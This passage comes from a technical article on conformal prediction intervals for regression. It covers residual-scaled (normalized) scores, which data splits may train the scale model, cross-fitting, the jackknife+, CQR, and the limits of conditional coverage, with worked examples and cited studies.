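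t can correct some of the formula's errors but not others. If s(x) is 20% too small for every case, t rises from 1.645 to 2.06 and the intervals are the same as they would be with the correct s(x). But if s(x) is right for flats and too small for windmills, no single t gives intervals of the right width for both.

### Origin and names

Papadopoulos and colleagues first proposed the method in 2002, fitting a second regression to the log absolute errors. Later papers often credit work from 2008 and 2011 instead, as Romano and colleagues do. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals* (2023) credits papers on nearest-neighbour regression with introducing normalized scores.

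The earlier of these is *Normalized nonconformity measures for regression conformal prediction* (2008), by Papadopoulos, Gammerman and Vovk. Its scale was based on the total distance from a case to its nearest neighbours in the training data, not on a trained model of the errors. The theory was that predictions are better where similar examples are close by. The same three researchers extended the idea in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2011). They defined six scores, some of which also used the spread of the neighbours' true values, and acknowledged the 2002 score as a precursor. Also in 2011, Papadopoulos and Haralambous returned to a trained error model. Their second neural network was linear, so that it would pick up the main variation in error size and ignore the noise.

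Lei and colleagues brought the method to a wider statistical audience under the name "locally weighted" conformal inference. Their scale is an estimate of the mean absolute deviation at x, which they prefer to the standard deviation because it is finite for some heavy-tailed distributions whose standard deviation is not. They tested the method on their simulated data with noise proportional to x, fitting a second smooth curve to the absolute residuals. Overall coverage was 89.9%, almost the same as with a constant width, and the intervals were about 11% shorter on average. The main difference was that coverage stayed near 90% across the range of x. The test favours the method because there is only one feature and the error size changes smoothly.

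"Normalized" is still a common name. Dewolf and colleagues use it and call s(x) the difficulty function. *Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation* (2026) also uses it and suggests training an auxiliary regressor on absolute residuals. Romano and colleagues say "locally adaptive", and *Efficient Normalized Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification for Anti-Cancer Drug Sensitivity Prediction* (2024) treats that term and "normalized" as synonyms. *SCALES* (2026), which describes a pipeline for evaluating language models, uses "residual-normalized", citing Lei and colleagues.

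Methods under any of these names can use different denominators. The drug-sensitivity paper lists the variance of an ensemble's predictions and a second model fitted to the residuals as options. The same proof shows that both give overall coverage.

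## Which data may train the residual-scale model

The coverage proof requires only that s does not depend on the threshold cases. Any other labelled cases may train s, including those that trained the predictor, and with enough care the threshold cases can be used too. The choice of training cases affects how well s predicts errors on new cases and how many labels remain for other uses.

### The predictor's own training cases

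The simplest option is to fit s to the predictor's residuals on its own training data. Zhang, Zame and van der Schaar (2020) describe the locally weighted method this way in *AutoCP*, using one half of the data to train both models and the other half to set the multiplier. Romano and colleagues used the same procedure for the scaled method in their experiments.

Overall coverage still holds, because neither model was trained on the threshold cases. But f was fitted to make its residuals on the training cases small. Romano and colleagues argue that s therefore underestimates the errors on new cases, which makes t large and the intervals less adaptive than they could be.

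A large t is harmless by itself because it cancels any shrinkage that is by the same proportion everywhere. Problems arise when the shrinkage is uneven, which is common because a flexible model fits some cases more closely than others.

In ordinary linear regression, the difference between training residuals and errors on new cases can be calculated exactly. Suppose the linear model is correct and the noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere. Each training case has a leverage h between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly its outcome affects its own fitted value. Its training residual has standard deviation σ√(1 − h), while the error on a new case with the same features has standard deviation σ√(1 + h). A flat might have h = 0.02, and the only windmill in the data h = 0.5. The training residuals then have standard deviations of 0.99σ for the flat and 0.71σ for the windmill, but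 the errors on new cases have standard deviations of 1.01σ and 1.22σ. A scale model fitted to the training residuals would therefore wrongly predict larger errors for flats than for windmills.

In the extreme case, a neural network fits its training set almost perfectly. Its training residuals are then all close to zero, so they contain little information about which new cases are hard. If s is the same tiny number for both groups in the two-group example, calibration restores the constant half-width of 3.85, which covers 80% of the hard cases.

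A scale fitted to training residuals often loses only some of its adaptivity. Romano and colleagues stopped training their networks early to avoid overfitting, and such a scale still made the intervals 16% shorter on average than constant-width ones. In a simulation with random forests and some outliers, the average length fell only from 2.91 to 2.86. Neither comparison included a scale trained on fresh residuals, so it is hard to tell how much adaptivity overfitting removed.

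Training f and s together runs the same risk. *SPACR* (Messoudi, Rousseau and Destercke, 2026) trains one network to output both. Its loss is the sum of the average absolute error, the average scale, and five times the average amount by which errors exceed the scale. Raising the scale slightly at x adds that increase to the loss, but reduces the loss by five times as much whenever the error exceeds the scale. The best scale is therefore the 80th percentile of the absolute error at x, but the network learns it from errors on training cases. A separate calibration set protects coverage. On a bike-sharing data set, the 90% intervals had a median width of 1.29, compared with 1.36 for constant-width intervals. The median width was also 1.29 when a detached layer of the network learned the scale.

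### The cases that set the multiplier

Residuals on the calibration data don't have this bias, but training s on them and then using the same cases to set t can make coverage fail badly.

Suppose s is so flexible that it reproduces every calibration residual. Every scaled residual then equals 1, so t = 1 whatever the coverage target. Suppose also that, for a new case, s copies the residual of the nearest calibration case. The interval then contains the true value exactly when the new error is no larger than its neighbour's. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, each is equally likely to be the larger, so coverage is 50% whether the target is 90% or 99%.

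Most models smooth over several cases instead of copying one. In the table below, s(x) is the average absolute residual of the k calibration cases nearest to x, and each calibration case counts as one of its own neighbours. The errors are independent and Laplace-distributed with the same scale everywhere, the target coverage is 90%, and the calibration set is very large.

| Cases averaged, k | Multiplier t from the reused cases | Actual coverage | Multiplier needed for 90% |
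|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 9.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 72% | 4.32 |
| 5 | 2.19 | 84% | 2.92 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 87% | 2.59 |
| 50 | 2.30 | 89% | 2.36 |

The problem is that a calibration case's own residual appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its scaled residual. A large error raises its own predicted size, s, so the ratio cannot exceed k. A new case's error does not affect s. For k of 2 or more, t equals ku with u = 1 − 0.1^(1/(k − 1)), and coverage is 1 − (1 + u)^(−k). Neither formula involves the size of the calibration set, so collecting more cases doesn't help if s still averages over k of them.

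The last row also shows how the mistake can go unnoticed. A rigid scale loses less than a percentage point, which is hard to detect in a test set of a few hundred cases. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) reports a similarly small shortfall in a different problem, where a new case should satisfy a two-stage rule with probability at least 25%. Over 100,000 simulated calibration sets of 40 cases, the probability was 24.4% when both stages used the same cases and 27.3% when each stage used fresh ones. With reused cases, the rule no longer had its guarantee.

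Choosing between candidate scales also counts as training. An analyst who tries five versions of s on the threshold split and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals has fitted s to those labels. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) warns that choosing a threshold and certifying it on the same data introduces an optimistic bias, which can lead to undercoverage or more variable coverage. It therefore tunes the score on one split and calibrates on another.

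### A separate scale split

The simplest valid arrangement that also avoids overfitted residuals divides the data into three parts. One trains the predictor f, the scale split trains s, and the threshold split sets t. Because f is not trained on the scale split, its errors there are typical of its errors on new cases.

In *Improving Adaptive Conformal Prediction Using Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Seedat, Jeffares and colleagues recommend this design and use it in their experiments. Their smallest data set, on concrete strength, had 1,030 cases. By their proportions, about 206 were for testing, 165 for training s, and 132 for setting t, which left only 527 for training the predictor f. They concede in a footnote that practitioners may get better results by training both models on the same data. A larger training set can improve f by more than the overfitted residuals damage s, but their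 experiments didn't test which effect is larger.

Their main proposal was to give s more information without using more labels. They trained another network to reconstruct a case's features after randomly corrupting some of them, and gave s the reconstruction error as an extra input. This error can be computed even for a new case because it requires only the features. If cases that are hard to reconstruct also tend to be hard to predict, s improves.

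Averaged over five runs, this made the intervals 3% to 10% narrower on six data sets, while coverage held. The largest relative gain was on a set of 2,161 student test results, contrary to Seedat and colleagues' claim that the smallest data sets gained least. The choice of reconstruction task mattered. On the student data, the reconstruction error correlated at 0.33 with the predictor's errors, compared with 0.06 for a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses the features and restores them. The autoencoder version widened the intervals on two of the six data sets.

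Narrow intervals still required labelled residuals. Using the reconstruction error itself as the scale, instead of a trained s, increased the average width across the data sets from 1.59 to 4.14. Adding unlabelled cases helped most when labels were scarce. It reduced the average width from 3.89 to 3.60 when 10% of the cases were labelled, but increased it slightly when 30% or 40% were labelled.

### The price in labels

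Every case put in the scale split leaves one fewer for the threshold split. With fewer threshold cases, the coverage any one user gets varies more around its average, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out.

The variance of that coverage is μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2), where n is the number of threshold cases and μ is the chosen rank divided by n + 1. At a 90% target, the standard deviation is about √(0.09/n). The last column of the table shows how much the multiplier varies if the scaled residuals are normal.

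| Threshold cases | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Standard deviation of t, relative to its size |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 13% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 9% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 6% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 3% |

Moving 100 cases from a threshold split of 200 to the scale split raises the standard deviation of coverage from 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points. If the threshold split has 1,000 cases, moving 100 has almost no effect on the standard deviation.

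### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting removes the need for a separate scale split by producing honest residuals from the training cases. Boruah used it in the steel-fatigue study:

1. Divide the training cases into five folds.
2. For each fold, fit the predictor on the other four and compute the absolute residuals on the omitted fold.
3. Train s on all of these out-of-fold residuals together.
4. Fit the final predictor on all the training cases.
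5. Set t on a separate threshold split.

Every training case helps fit both f and s, but each case's residual comes from a model that wasn't trained on it. The full 90% guarantee holds because neither f nor s is fitted on the threshold split. The residuals only approximate the final predictor's errors on new cases, since each fold's model was trained on four-fifths of the training data and probably makes slightly larger errors. If those errors are larger by about the same proportion everywhere, t compensates for the difference.

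The steel data consisted of 437 samples with 25 features describing composition and processing. Fatigue strength ranged from 225 to 1,190 megapascals (MPa). Each of 50 random splits set aside a fifth of the samples for testing and a quarter of the rest for calibration, which left about 262 for training. The predictor was a gradient-boosting model with an average error of 18.3 MPa. The standard deviation of its errors was 40.9 MPa for the quarter of steels with the highest predicted strength, compared with 15.7 MPa for the others.

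| | Constant width | Cross-fitted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Average width | 97.9 MPa | 95.0 MPa |
| Coverage, lowest quarter by predicted strength | 97.9% | 90.7% |
| Coverage, second quarter | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| Coverage, third quarter | 96.6% | 90.1% |
| Coverage, highest quarter | 75.8% | 87.2% |
| Width, highest quarter | 97.9 MPa | 169.5 MPa |

The cross-fitted scale narrowed the intervals for the weaker steels to about 65–72 MPa and widened them for the strongest ones. The small difference in average width is well within the variation between splits. Overall coverage had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across splits, roughly what sampling error would produce with 87 calibration and 87 test cases.

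Boruah says that without cross-fitting the method would be effectively the same as the constant-width one. That is plausible for a boosted model on so little data, but none of the seven methods compared used a scale trained on in-sample residuals, so the study doesn't measure how much of the benefit came from cross-fitting. It does show that a cross-fitted scale can work with a few hundred labels.

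### Doing without a threshold split

The same idea can be extended so that every labelled case helps both to train the models and to set the width. The jackknife omits one case at a time, refits the predictor on the rest, and records the error on the omitted case, then places a quantile of these errors around the full model's prediction. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) notes that the method has no general finite-sample guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues give readers the exercise of constructing a case where the jackknife intervals never contain the truth, even though omitting one example rarely changes the predictions much.

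The jackknife+, from *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), also uses the refitted models' predictions for the new case. If f₋ᵢ is the predictor trained without case i and Rᵢ is its absolute error on that case, the lower end of the interval comes from the values f₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ and the upper end from f₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. Coverage is at least 1 − 2α for exchangeable data, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) points out that the factor of 2 is unavoidable without further assumptions. If the regression algorithm is stable, coverage reaches the 90% target, according to *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025). In practice coverage is usually near 90%, but this is not guaranteed without a stability assumption.

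Refitting once per fold instead of once per case takes less computation but weakens the coverage bound to 1 − 2α − √(2/n). With 500 labelled cases and a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is about 74%.

These guarantees extend to scaled residuals. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) explains that a close relative of the jackknife+, leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction, has the same guarantee for any score. If the predictor is already frozen, only s needs refitting, and the method for m calibration cases becomes:

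1. For each case i, train a scale s₋ᵢ on the other m − 1 cases and compute Vᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| / s₋ᵢ(xᵢ).
2. For a new case x, compute the m products Vᵢ · s₋ᵢ(x).
3. Use the product with rank ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the half-width.

A residual can no longer shrink its own scaled value. In the nearest-neighbour example, the multiplier would be close to the one in the last column of that table, and coverage would be close to 90%. The copying scale would need very wide intervals to reach that coverage, which is appropriate for such a poor model. The proof still guarantees only 80% coverage.

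*Adaptive Conformal Regression with Jackknife+ Rescaled Scores* (Deutschmann, Rigotti and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) also uses calibration data to rescale the scores, with a formal guarantee of overall coverage. Their later version, *Adaptive Conformal Regression with Split-Jackknife+ Scores* (2024), reports that the method is more robust to overfitting than the original recipe, which estimates the scale from the predictor's training data. This is more direct evidence against using training residuals than a comparison with constant-width intervals.

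Recent work applies the same leave-one-out principle to other reused quantities. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) trains a model to choose the coverage level by treating each calibration case in turn as the new one. *Calibration Count Reuse* (2026) concerns classifiers whose scores depend on how often each label occurs in the calibration data. One of its constructions tries each possible label for the new case and scores every case using label counts that exclude that case's own label. This treats the new and old cases identically, which restores the exact ranking argument. The equivalent for s would be to retrain it for every candidate value of y, which is rarely computationally feasible when y is continuous.

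### Dividing a small labelled set

If the predictor is already fixed, as with a commercial model, every label can go to training s or setting the multiplier t. It makes sense to choose the size of the threshold split first, because its effect on coverage is known in advance. With 400 labelled cases, 199 could set t, which gives coverage a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and the other 201 could train s. Using 199 avoids rounding at the 90%, 95% and 99% targets.

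A scale split of that size supports only a simple model. For normal errors, the average absolute residual has a relative standard error of about 8% with 100 cases and about 15% with 25. Two hundred cases are therefore enough to distinguish a few kinds of house, but not dozens of combinations of age, district and size. Cross-validation within the scale split can check whether a trained s predicts errors better than a constant. If it doesn't, a constant-width interval calibrated on the threshold split alone is the better choice. Adding the scale-split labels to the threshold split would forfeit the exact guarantee, because they influenced that choice. With fewer than about 100 labels, it is sensible to choose a constant width from the start and use every label to set it.

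If the same labels also have to train the predictor, cross-fitting is usually the better use of them. The steel study's split, which reserves a quarter of the non-test cases for calibration, is a reasonable starting point. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (Das, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual equal split between training and calibration isn't optimal in general. Das and colleagues recommend training and calibration sets of the same order for linear regression, and a growing training share for models that learn more slowly. Their theory covers constant-width intervals with homoscedastic errors, so it is only a rough guide here.

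They also propose finding the best training share on small subsets of the data and extrapolating. For example, for a kernel regression with four features, the training set's size should grow as the square of the calibration set's size. If a 60% training share gives the shortest intervals with 200 cases, their formula gives about 85% for 2,000. An analyst who wants to keep the exact coverage guarantee should run this search on cases that will not later be used to set t.

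The same caution applies to small settings such as the constant that keeps s(x) away from zero. Boruah set a floor at a tenth of the mean training residual, which is safe. Messoudi and colleagues used 5% of the average predicted scale on the calibration cases. This uses no labels, but it treats the calibration cases differently from the new case, so strictly speaking the ranking argument no longer applies. With many calibration cases, the effect should be negligible.

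Once t is set, both models have to stay as they are. Retraining s on the scale and threshold splits together may improve it, but the old t applies only to the old s. Recomputing t on the same cases brings back the 50% problem in a milder form, so a retrained s needs new threshold cases.

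## How the widths change

Once s and t are fixed, the interval at x has width 2t·s(x), so the average width is 2t times the average of s(x). The result is easiest to calculate when every error is a scale times a common noise,

Y − f(X) = σ(X)·ε,

where ε has the same distribution for every x. If s(x) equals σ(x), the scaled residual is |ε|. With a large threshold split, t settles at z, the value that |ε| stays below with probability 1 − α, and

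average width = 2 · E[σ(X)] · z.

In the two-group example, the average of σ is 2 and z is 1.645, so the average half-width is 3.29. The constant half-width is 3.85, so scaling makes the average interval 14.5% narrower.

Scaling narrows the intervals much more at a 99% coverage target than at 80%. At 99%, the average half-width falls from 6.98 with a constant width to 5.15 with scaling, a reduction of 26%. At 80%, it falls only from 2.58 to 2.56. A constant width can reach 80% coverage overall while covering only 61% of the hard cases, but to reach 99% it must be wide enough to cover all but the largest errors on the hard cases.

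The saving is also small when error sizes differ only a little. Let w be the standard deviation of σ(X) divided by its mean. For normal errors and small w, the saving is about (z²/2 − 1)·w², which is 0.35w² at a 90% target. If w is 20%, scaling saves between 1% and 2%.

*COINS* (2026) includes a simulation with a single feature x between 0 and 2 and normal noise whose standard deviation is x + ½, up to a maximum of 2. The constant-width 90% intervals had an average width of 5.07, and the scaled intervals averaged 4.81, which is 5% narrower. If the scale were known exactly, the formula would give an average width of 4.73.

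### Equal coverage is not the shortest choice

The formula describes intervals with the same coverage at every x. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) points out that these are the shortest intervals with 90% coverage at each x if the noise is symmetric and its density decreases away from zero. But the conformal guarantee only requires 90% coverage overall, and a rule that covers hard cases less often can have a smaller average width.

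Suppose both groups in the example have 90% coverage. At the ends of the intervals, errors are three times as dense for easy cases as for hard ones. Lengthening every easy interval slightly and shortening every hard one by the same amount therefore adds three times as much coverage as it removes. Shifting width from hard cases to easy ones continues to increase overall coverage until the two densities are equal. The table shows the result for this example and for the version in which only a tenth of the cases are hard.

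| Share of hard cases | Rule | Half-width, easy | Half-width, hard | Average half-width | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Constant | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 99.99% | 80% |
| 50% | Scaled | 1.64 | 4.93 | 3.29 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | Shortest average | 2.04 | 4.22 | 3.13 | 96% | 84% |
| 10% | Constant | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 95% | 48% |
| 10% | Scaled | 1.64 | 4.93 | 1.97 | 90% | 90% |
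| 10% | Shortest average | 1.78 | 2.96 | 1.90 | 92% | 68% |

When hard cases are rare, scaling makes the average interval slightly wider than the constant-width interval, even though the scale is exactly right. The constant-width interval is narrower only because it misses more than half of the hard cases. A wider average interval is therefore not evidence that a residual-scale model has failed.

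The table suggests another reason why adding a constant to s(x) can help. When half the cases are hard, adding 1 to the mean absolute residuals of 0.80 and 2.39 reduces the average half-width from 3.29 to 3.14, but coverage of the hard cases falls to 83%. Some of the improvement that Romano and colleagues saw from their constant may have come from covering fewer hard cases in this way.

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) generalizes the argument. The rule with the shortest average length includes every outcome whose density, given x, exceeds a cutoff that is the same for all x. Ranking cases by absolute residual produces this rule if the predictor is right on average and the noise is symmetric, has a single peak and doesn't depend on x. Scaled residuals don't necessarily produce it, but if the density of |ε| never increases as |ε| grows, no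 random mixture of multipliers gives a shorter average length than a single multiplier t with the same coverage. In the *COINS* simulation, the common cutoff is a density of about 0.07, and the resulting intervals cover 97% of the least noisy cases and 85% of the noisiest.

Without Liu's condition on the density, a method can reduce average width without making the intervals more useful. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which absolute errors lie between 0 and 1 and the probability of an error below r is r². An ordinary 90% interval has width 2√0.9, or 1.90. Giving a random 5% of cases an interval of zero length and the rest an interval with 94.7% coverage keeps overall coverage at 90% but reduces the average width to 1.85.

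The same tension appears in real data. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared conformal methods on 12 data sets and found that better conditional coverage often came with larger prediction sets.

### The cost when errors are homoscedastic

When every case has the same error size, a trained s(x) still varies a little because it has learned some noise. Romano and colleagues note that scaling then produces longer intervals than the constant-width method, and they suggest that this variation is the cause.

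If the model's errors are normal and random error in s(x) has a relative standard deviation of v, the average width grows by about ½z²v². At a 90% target, the average width grows by about 3% when v is 15% and by nearly 10% when v is 25%. This happens because intervals that are too short lose more coverage than those that are too long by the same amount gain, so t has to rise.

Comparing this with the saving of 0.35w² gives a rough break-even point. At a 90% target, scaling narrows the average interval only if true error sizes vary by more than about twice the random error in s(x). For a model that effectively pools 25 cases, the random error is 15%, so true error sizes need to vary by about 30%. An analyst may still accept a wider average interval in return for more even coverage.

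### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates the ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, one model predicts the 5th percentile of y given x and another predicts the 95th. Each uses the pinball loss, which penalises overprediction and underprediction at different rates. For the 5th percentile, the loss is 0.05 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the prediction and 0.95 for each unit by which it falls short. If a share p of outcomes is below the prediction, raising the prediction slightly reduces the average loss by 0.05(1 − p) per unit for the outcomes above it and increases it by 0.95p per unit for those below. These changes cancel when p = 0.05, so the average loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes are below the prediction.

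The estimated percentiles don't guarantee 90% coverage, so Romano and colleagues calibrate them with a method they call conformalized quantile regression (CQR). For each calibration case, the score is how far the outcome lies outside the estimated range, or minus the distance to the nearer end if it lies inside. If the range for a windmill is 400 to 620 thousand, a sale at 640 scores 20 and a sale at 580 scores −40. The ranking argument applies unchanged to these scores. Both ends of the range then move outwards by the score at the usual rank, or inwards if that score is negative.

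CQR has two advantages over a residual-scale model. It estimates the percentiles needed for the chosen target, so it lets the shape of the errors vary from case to case, whereas using a single multiplier assumes that errors have the same shape in every case. It also keeps the direction of the errors, so the interval can extend further above the typical outcome than below it. Romano and colleagues add that CQR is trained to estimate the interval itself, so fitting the training data closely harms it less than it harms a scale model, whose training residuals shrink as the fit gets closer.

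An asymmetric interval isn't always shorter, though. Suppose the outcomes at some x follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and f(x) = 1. The symmetric 90% interval runs from −0.30 to 2.30 and has width 2.61. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.05 and 3.00, so the quantile interval has width 2.94. The shortest interval runs from 0 to 2.30. The quantile interval is longer because it must leave out 5% of outcomes on each side, so it excludes some of the most likely outcomes and extends far into the long tail.

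Quantile regression has other weak points:

- Without calibration, its coverage is unreliable. In Romano and colleagues' tests it was 92.6% with random forests and 88.5% with neural networks. They cite other work with a 95% target in which coverage ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on how the networks were tuned.
- The estimated lower percentile can exceed the upper one. This is rare when the two are as far apart as the 5th and 95th, but correcting it still reduced the average width of the neural-network CQR intervals from 1.40 to 1.35.
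- CQR adds the same correction to narrow and wide intervals. Xie, Barber and Candès (2024), in *Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals*, call this suboptimal for heteroscedastic data, although they note that a version with corrections proportional to width had not given narrower intervals.
- Each coverage target needs its own pair of percentiles. A residual-scale model needs only a new t.

### The 2019 comparison

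Romano and colleagues tested the three methods on 11 data sets with a 90% target and averaged the results over 20 random splits of each. They had rescaled the outcomes, so widths are comparable across data sets.

| Model | Constant width | Scaled | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 3.06 | 2.94 | not tested |
| Random forests | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Neural networks | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 |

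Scaling shortened the random-forest intervals by 19%, and CQR shortened them by 37%. CQR beat both alternatives on ten of the 11 data sets.

The comparison probably understates what scaling can do. The residual-scale models were trained on the predictor's residuals from its own training data, which is the weakest of the usual arrangements. For the random forests, cross-validation also tuned the percentiles that CQR estimated, selecting a narrower range than the nominal 5th to 95th. Scaling had no equivalent tuning, since its added constant stayed at 1.

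### Where the comparison stands now

Later tests don't show a general advantage for CQR. Xie and colleagues used the same 11 data sets with their own implementations. CQR intervals were still much narrower than scaled intervals on the blog and Facebook data, but on three sets of medical spending data the scaled intervals had an average width of about 2.07 and the CQR intervals about 2.60.

In 2026, Messoudi and colleagues ran experiments on 14 data sets, using the same kind of neural network for every method. At a 90% target, the scaled intervals had a smaller median width than the constant ones on nine data sets, the same width to two decimal places on four, and a larger one on the wine-quality data (0.36 against 0.34). Most differences were small, and the largest was 11%, on counts of trees in satellite images. CQR intervals were wider than the scaled ones on ten data sets, equally wide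 on two and narrower on two.

These are median widths, which can favour adaptive methods. In the two-group example, when a tenth of the cases are hard, the scaled half-width has a median of 1.64, which is below the constant half-width of 1.93, but its mean is above 1.93. The results are therefore weak evidence about average width, but they suggest that the large gaps of 2019 depended on the data and the implementation.

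The shape of the errors also affects the ranking. *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly reversed the sign of outcomes to make skewed data gradually more symmetric. All the methods compared gave similar widths when the outcomes were symmetric. As skewness increased, a method that estimates the whole distribution as a histogram gave the narrowest intervals, but it required a lot of computation.

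Predictors have also improved. Tabular foundation models are pretrained networks that take a table of labelled cases as input and predict new cases without further training. Many return a distribution for each case instead of a single number. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models on 81 regression data sets. The models' 90% intervals were narrow and covered close to 90% of outcomes overall without any calibration. Conformal adjustments helped little and didn't reliably close gaps in coverage between subgroups. XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree method, gave the widest intervals in the comparison, but they still covered far too few outcomes.

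For a predictor like these, a separate residual-scale model can't narrow the intervals much further. It is more useful when the predictor returns only a single number, as two of the nine foundation models that Zhao and colleagues tested on regression still do.

### Optimising the width

The usual way of training s(x) aims at accurate predictions of the error, and short intervals are only a by-product. Xie and colleagues instead start from a fitted predictor and scale and improve both by gradient boosting, which adds a series of small corrections. For scaled intervals, the loss is the average width itself,

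2 · (average of s) · (90% quantile of the scaled residuals).

Boosting uses only the training data and stops at a point chosen by cross-validation. A separate calibration set then determines t, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

| Data set | Scaled | Scaled, boosted | CQR | CQR, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog comments | 2.06 | 0.97 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Facebook comments, first version | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
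| Medical spending, panel 19 | 2.07 | 1.69 | 2.55 | 2.14 |

The 53% reduction on the blog data shows that a conventionally trained scale can be far from the one that gives the shortest intervals. But a model can lower the loss by covering hard cases less often, as in the two-group example. Xie and colleagues warn that the shortest intervals tend to cover too much where outcomes vary little and too little where they vary a lot. They offer a different loss for users who care more about even coverage.

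In *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, Le Bars and Humbert (2025) train the predictor f to minimise the 90th percentile of the absolute errors instead of the mean squared error, because that percentile is the half-width of a constant-width interval. In the exponential example, this moves f(x) from 1 to 1.15 and reduces the width from 2.61 to 2.30, the shortest possible. However, f(x) no longer estimates the mean.

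Their adaptive version then fits a quantile regression to the 90th percentile of the absolute residuals and calibrates by adding a constant instead of multiplying by a constant. On simulated data with four kinds of noise, including skewed and heavy-tailed noise, its intervals were on average shorter than or about as long as those from scaling and CQR. When the predictor is frozen, only the second step is available.

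Training a network on interval width can also be unstable. Messoudi and colleagues tested DOICR (Directly Optimized Inductive Conformal Regression), which recalculates the multiplier on part of the training data in every pass and minimises the resulting width. At a 99% target, it gave the narrowest intervals on several data sets. At a 90% target, its mean coverage on Brazilian house prices was 72%, with a standard deviation of 40 points over five runs. Four normal runs and one with zero coverage would produce those figures. Calibration should prevent zero coverage, so the cause was probably a numerical failure.

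### Restoring the sign

A residual-scale model learns from absolute residuals, so its intervals extend equally far in both directions. Marques and Graziadei (2026), in *Skew-adaptive conformal prediction*, add a third model, g(x), to tilt them. The interval runs from

f(x) − t·s(x)·e^(−g(x)) to f(x) + t·s(x)·e^(g(x)).

A positive g(x) lengthens the upper side and shortens the lower one, and g(x) = 0 gives the ordinary scaled interval. The procedure has three steps after f and s are trained:

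1. Compute the signed scaled residual (y − f(x))/s(x) for each training case.
2. Apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, which keeps the sign but compresses large values roughly as a logarithm does, and train g to predict the result.
3. On the calibration cases, divide each positive error by s(x)·e^(g(x)) and the size of each negative error by s(x)·e^(−g(x)), then choose t by rank as usual.

Overall coverage holds for the same reason as before. For the earlier predictor whose true values are always f(x) + 3, every signed scaled residual is 1, so g(x) is 0.88 and the interval runs from f(x) − 0.5 to f(x) + 3. This interval is about 3.5 wide instead of 6, which helps when the predictor can't be corrected.

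Marques and Graziadei report narrower intervals than both scaling and CQR on a variety of data sets. They also use the calibration sample to estimate how much the tilt will narrow the intervals, and these estimates closely matched the reduction on test data.

The tilt can widen the interval, because g doesn't minimise width. In the exponential example, g learns a value of about −0.1 when trained with squared loss. The compression reduces the influence of the few large positive errors, so the interval tilts away from the long tail and its width rises from 2.6 to about 2.9.

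In *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026) use a penalty to control how asymmetric the intervals are. A strong penalty keeps them symmetric, and weakening it lets them become gradually more skewed. They find that allowing some asymmetry helps most when the sample is small or the predictor is biased.

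## Coverage on easy and hard cases

Conformal calibration guarantees 90% coverage only across all cases together, whereas someone buying a windmill wants an interval that contains the true value for nine windmills in ten. In the two-group example, scaling by the true standard deviation also gave 90% coverage on the hard cases, but only because the scale was correct and the error distributions had the same shape in both groups.

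More data doesn't remove the problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Assessment* that if the predictor stabilizes as the sample grows, the coverage of constant-width intervals at each x converges to a fixed value. That value can be far from the target if the noise varies with x or the predictor is biased.

### Why exact conditional coverage is impossible without assumptions

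The ideal guarantee would hold at every x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) given X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

No method with bounded intervals can guarantee the target coverage at every input for every possible data distribution. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) credits this result to Vovk in 2012 and to Lei and Wasserman in 2014. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that it applies when the features are continuous.

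A finite sample contains no information about most small regions of the feature space. Suppose a method uses 1,000 labelled houses and achieves 90% coverage at every x, whatever the market is like. Consider the houses most similar to one particular windmill, a set so small that only one house in a million belongs to it. Now imagine a second market, identical to the first except that every house in this set sells for a billion.

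A sample of 1,000 houses has at most a 0.1% chance of including any house from the set. Data from the two markets are therefore nearly always the same, and so are the intervals the method returns. In the second market, its intervals for houses in the set must contain one billion at least 90% of the time. In the first market, they must therefore contain it at least 89.9% of the time, even though no house there sells for close to that much. The same argument works for any other price, so the interval must contain every price with probability at least 89.9%, which makes its expected length infinite.

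The argument fails if the features allow only a few kinds of case and each kind is common, because the sample then includes examples of them all. It also fails if the distribution of errors can change only gradually with x, because that rules out the second market.

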